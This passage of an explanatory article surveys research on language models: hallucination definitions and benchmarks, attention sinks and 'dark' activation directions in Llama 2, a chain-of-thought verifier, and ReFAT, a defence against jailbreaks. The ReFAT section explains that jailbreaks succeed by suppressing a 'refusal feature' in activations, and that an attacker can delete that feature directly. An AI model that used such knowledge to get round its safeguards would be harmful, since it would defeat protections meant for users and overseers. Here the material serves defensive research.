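The simplest was to end the text as soon as the end-of-text token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. This left 14 facts, 58% of them right. A more accurate method had the model write three more biographies of the same person and stopped the original where it began to disagree with them. This left 13 facts, 68% of them right. The group also had the model write five versions of each sentence and keep the one that agreed most with the other biographies. Combined with early stopping, this kept 17 facts at about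 the same accuracy. Stopping by comparison took about 16 times as much computation as the simplest method, and adding the choice among sentences took nearly 40 times as much.

The group also let Llama 2 query the question-answering system used in Toolformer. One call per text did not help. With unlimited calls, 54% of the facts were right, but the texts were much shorter and 54 of the 500 contained no facts. The model made calls when convenient rather than when it lacked information, and it could not handle wrong answers. Llama 2 had seen only one example of a call in its instructions and had no training on calls, so these results do not count against Toolformer's training method.

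All these remedies lose correct facts as well as wrong ones. Even the ideal cut removed 58% of the correct facts along with 92% of the errors. Spataru and colleagues recommend early stopping mainly where a false statement does more harm than a missing one, as in medical advice.

### What counts as a hallucination

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which Cancedda wrote with seven co-authors, defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text the user has supplied. This is narrower than the common usage, in which any false statement by a language model is often called a hallucination. The paper treats whether the output is true as a separate question, called factuality. Cancedda has also worked on reducing hallucination by changing a model's activations.

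Hallucinations and factual errors do not always coincide. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 may give Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is out of date, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If a user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is true but a hallucination, because it contradicts the document. The distinction matters because newer information would correct the first answer but not the second.

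Bang and colleagues recommended three existing tests for consistency with a supplied text and built three new ones for consistency with training data. One has 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, and another requires longer answers on Wikipedia topics. The third has questions about things that do not exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", where the correct answer is some form of "I don't know". A program generates new questions for each evaluation, so that developers cannot train their models on the answers.

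The table shows four of the 13 models they tested, with all figures in percent. The first three columns of figures are for the short questions, and the last is the share of invented things that the model treated as real.

| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong when it answered | Correct overall | Accepted invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 40.8 |
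| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 42.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 81.2 | 17.3 | 86.4 |

The largest Llama model was the most reliable when it answered, but it declined more than half of the questions. GPT-4o almost never declined and gave the most correct answers, but also many more wrong ones. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not indicate how current models perform.

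The definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. The group therefore assumed that the data included Wikipedia and checked the answers against Wikipedia. An answer that contradicts Wikipedia but agrees with another page in the training data would count as a hallucination in the test, though not under the definition. The questions about invented things largely avoid this problem, since no training data should describe those things.

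## Studying and changing the internal workings of language models

Cancedda wrote of large language models that "we do not really understand how they work" in the abstract of his Cambridge talk in November 2024. The abstract describes two results of his attempts to understand them. One is a training method that makes models harder to trick into answering harmful requests, and the other is an explanation of why models attend so strongly to the first token of a text, which he had found "unexpectedly" while exploring something else.

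That explanation comes from *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024), where he also gives a more practical reason for the research. He argues that a better understanding of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, is important for making them safer. He wants to make the models "more transparent, controllable, and trustworthy", but concedes that the same knowledge could help people who intend harm. He does not discuss AI regulation or catastrophic risks in the paper.

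### Attention sinks

Every layer of a language model adds to a token's activations, which in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 are a list of 5,120 numbers. After the last layer, a table of weights called the unembedding matrix turns the list into a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Researchers often apply this matrix to the activations from earlier layers as well, to see which tokens would score highest at that point. This method reveals little about signals that barely affect the scores, and Cancedda set out to study those signals.

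He used a standard tool, singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix W into three:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the space of activations. Each has a singular value in Σ, which is how far the scores move when the activations move a distance of 1 along that direction. Cancedda sorted the directions from largest singular value to smallest and cut them into 20 equal bands, each with 256 directions in the 13-billion-parameter model. He called the band with the smallest values "dark", after the dark matter of astrophysics. He also split up the embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into numbers.

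A spectral filter keeps some bands and removes the rest. If V₁ holds the directions to keep, the filter replaces the activations h with V₁V₁ᵀh. Cancedda suspected that models used the dark band to carry information about the text as a whole without affecting the choice of the next word. He applied filters at one point in the network at a time and measured the loss on 405 passages of English web text. If the dark signals were noise, removing them would barely change the loss.

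In the 13-billion-parameter model, Cancedda filtered the output of the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, in layer 3 (counting from 0). The loss stayed high until he restored the last 5% of directions.

The reason lies in the attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head gives the available tokens weights that add up to 1 and combines what it copies from them in those proportions. A head that specialises in computer code has nothing useful to copy when the text is a recipe, but its weights must still add up to 1. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues had found that models put such surplus attention on the first few tokens, which they called attention sinks.

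Cancedda worked out how Llama 2 creates attention sinks. At layer 3, the 13-billion-parameter model adds a very large, almost entirely dark vector to the activations of the special marker that starts every text. Heads that need a sink then attend to the marker, but what they copy from it is small and has almost no effect on the next-token scores. The last few layers erase the vector.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head can copy a vector of length 0.1 from the marker and vectors of length 5 from two other tokens. If it gives all three tokens equal weight, it can add a vector of length up to 3.4 to the activations. If it puts 98% of its weight on the marker and 1% on each of the others, the added vector has length at most 0.2, so the head barely changes the activations.

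To check that the dark band serves mainly as a sink, Cancedda swapped the filtered bands between passages instead of deleting them. The marker comes first in every passage, so its activations are always the same and the swap left them intact, while scrambling those of all the other tokens. Restoring the last band no longer brought a sudden improvement, but the improvement reappeared when he filtered only the marker.

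He then built filters that always keep the dark band. Removing a quarter of the other directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74, which means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from about 8.5% to 6.5%. With 10% of directions removed after layer 3, the model still wrote sensibly about grizzly bears, but when a filter removed dark signals instead, it wrote strings like "the E, the S, the E". Removing random directions after layer 3 also ruined the text. The text began to improve when he moved the random filter one layer later, whereas the filter that removed dark signals still produced nonsense when applied at layer 10. Cancedda suggested that developers might compress models by dropping the directions they do not need.

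He tested only Llama 2 models that had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, and warned that other models might work differently or not need sinks at all. Later research supports much of his account. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found sinks in many models, including small ones. When they trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, no sinks appeared. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) credit Cancedda with showing which activations create sinks and ask why sinks are useful. They argue that sinks stop tokens from mixing too much information. When they removed the opening marker from Gemma 7B's input, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed other tokens' activations much more.

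The main revision is the finding by Sun, Canziani and colleagues that attention sinks do not depend on the very large activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), they traced these activations to the same feed-forward parts of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models as Cancedda had. They also trained new 7-billion-parameter models with different designs. Adding a step that rescales each block's output cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 46% to 45%. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) also describes a way to suppress the large activations while keeping the sinks.

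Sun and colleagues also removed sinks by giving each head a gate that could reduce its output. The share of heads with a sink fell to 6%, and the model predicted text as well as before. In his talk abstract, Cancedda had called attention sinking "a necessary mechanism for their proper functioning". Sinks are not necessary for language models in general, though they may be for Llama 2 as Meta trained it.

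The dark band may also do more than he concluded. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) argues that these directions have an outsized effect on which token the model predicts next. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) examines their role in tokens after the first, which Cancedda's study left open, and uses them to measure how much a model relies on its context.

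### Refusing under attack

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes a defence that uses this direction, called the refusal feature. Lei Yu, an intern from the University of Toronto, wrote the paper with Karen Hambardzumyan, Virginie Do and Cancedda.

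To find the feature, they ran a model on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the end of each request. The feature r is the average for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones. To remove it from activations h, they computed

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ · h) + m

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The middle term takes out whatever lies along the refusal direction, and m puts back the amount that is normal for a harmless request.

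They then examined four very different methods of tricking models into answering harmful requests. When they succeeded, all four methods shifted the model's activations in roughly the opposite direction to the refusal feature, so that the harmful request resembled a harmless one. To test whether this shift made the attacks work, the group reset the feature to its usual value for harmful requests while the attacks ran. Nearly all the attacks then failed, and the quality of the model's text did not decline.

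Training a model to resist attacks usually requires searching for new attacks throughout training, which takes a lot of computation. Since the attacks had a common effect, Yu and colleagues simulated that effect instead. They trained models on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with helpful answers, plus 150 harmless requests that sound risky. On some of the harmful examples, they removed the refusal feature while the model learned to refuse, so that it had to find other signs of harm. The feature changes as the model learns, so they recomputed it every four steps. They did not alter the activations after training.

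The table compares the original models with versions given ordinary refusal training and versions trained on the same data with the new method, ReFAT. All figures are percentages. "Attacks on the prompt" is the average success rate of the four attack methods, and "feature removed" is the success rate of an attacker who can delete the refusal feature directly. The last two columns show the share of correct answers on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model answered.

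| Model | Training | Attacks on the prompt | Feature removed | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 16.6 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | 16.5 | 50.8 | 65.0 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | ReFAT | 7.8 | 10.4 | 65.2 | 97.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 70.9 | 85.6 | 58.9 | 92.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal training | 41.6 | 70.0 | 58.2 | 88.4 |
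| Mistral 7B | ReFAT | 18.4 | 21.1 | 58.2 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 7B | Original | 34.8 | 92.8 | 52.0 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Refusal training | 26.5 | 44.2 | 52.4 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 7B | ReFAT | 9.2 | 18.8 | 52.4 | 88.7 |

ReFAT cut the success rate of attacks on the prompt by between half and three quarters, with little loss of usefulness. It made Mistral more likely to refuse harmless requests, but ordinary refusal training had the same effect. On average, attacks also succeeded less often against ReFAT than against the three other defences in the study, although two of those defences did better against some of the attacks on Llama.

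It also needed much less computation. Each training step took 1.5 forward passes (runs of the model) and one backward pass (the calculation of how to adjust it). Two of the competing methods needed 11 of each, and the third needed 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes. Yu and colleagues report a 1,700-fold reduction compared with the third, but that figure counts only forward passes. Counting both kinds, the reduction is about 1,000-fold.

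The defence still failed when an attack made Llama answer in Italian or heavy slang. The group had computed the feature from standard English requests and recommended using more varied ones. They also warned that better defences could make people overconfident, and that a model's operator could use the same training to suppress unwelcome but harmless content.

Later research has challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Wollschläger and colleagues reported finding several independent directions that do. This weakens the explanation behind ReFAT more than its measured results. But since ReFAT removes only one direction per layer at a time, an attack might still work through directions that the training left in place.

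Cancedda also co-wrote three papers in 2025 that apply related methods to other problems. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* identifies a direction in a model's activations that controls how much uncertainty its answers express, and adjusts it to reduce the confident errors that tests such as HalluLens measure. CASAL trains a model to answer the questions it can answer correctly and decline the others. This builds into the model's weights an effect that otherwise requires changing its activations each time it runs. LUNAR makes a model unlearn chosen information by redirecting the relevant activations towards those that occur when it responds that it cannot answer.

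### Checking reasoning steps

Language models often solve problems in written steps, known as a chain of thought. Most methods for catching mistakes in these steps use the text, the output probabilities or the raw activations. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao and colleagues instead examined how Llama 3.1 8B computed each step. Their method has four stages.

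1. **Replace.** Raw activations are hard to interpret, so the group replaced the feed-forward part of each layer with a transcoder, a network trained to do the same job using features that people can often interpret. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at once.
2. **Trace.** For each reasoning step, a program works backwards from the output to find which features influenced which others. The result is an attribution graph.
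3. **Summarise.** The program keeps the most influential parts of the graph and describes them in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers and how densely they were connected.
4. **Classify.** A separate program learns from labelled examples which of these patterns accompany mistakes.

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct step. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect method scores 100%. The table gives the scores on logic expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

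| Test | Share of steps that are wrong | Best other method | Graph method | Graph method, trained on all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2 | 58.8 | 75.9 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2 | 76.5 | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| School mathematics | 6.6 | 62.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

The graphs contain information that the other methods don't capture. On arithmetic, simple classifiers trained on the raw activations scored about 54, while an equally simple one trained on the graph descriptions scored 89.5.

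Even with a score of 92.5, most of the steps the method flags are correct, because mistakes are rare. When set to catch 95% of the arithmetic mistakes, it also flags 37% of the correct steps. In 1,000 steps with 12 mistakes, it would find about 11 of them and raise about 366 false alarms. The school mathematics result is less certain than those for logic and arithmetic because its labels came only from a larger language model. For logic and arithmetic, the group accepted a label only when a program gave the same label as that model.

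The classifier did poorly on kinds of problem it had not been trained on. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0 on school mathematics, below the best existing method. After training on school mathematics, it scored 55.1 on arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues concluded that mistakes leave different traces in different tasks. Training on all three kinds of problem together worked well for arithmetic and school mathematics, so one classifier can learn several patterns if it is trained on examples of each.

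The group also used the graphs to correct two mistakes. When asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph showed a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In the second case, the model calculated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −42, and strengthening a multiplication feature changed its answer to the correct −41. These corrections are good evidence that the features helped cause the mistakes, but two hand-picked examples cannot show how often such repairs would work.

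Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to be a practical verifier. It requires training a transcoder for every layer, which they did on 32 high-end GPUs, and then building a graph for every reasoning step. They present it as a scientific instrument for developers with full access to a model. They also note that transcoders and attribution graphs only approximate what the original model does, and that their results come from one model of one size.

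Koishekenov and Cancedda also worked with Aldo Lipani on improving language models' reasoning. Their 2025 paper *Encode, Think, Decode* describes training a model to run a few of its middle layers repeatedly, which gives it more computation before it produces the next token.
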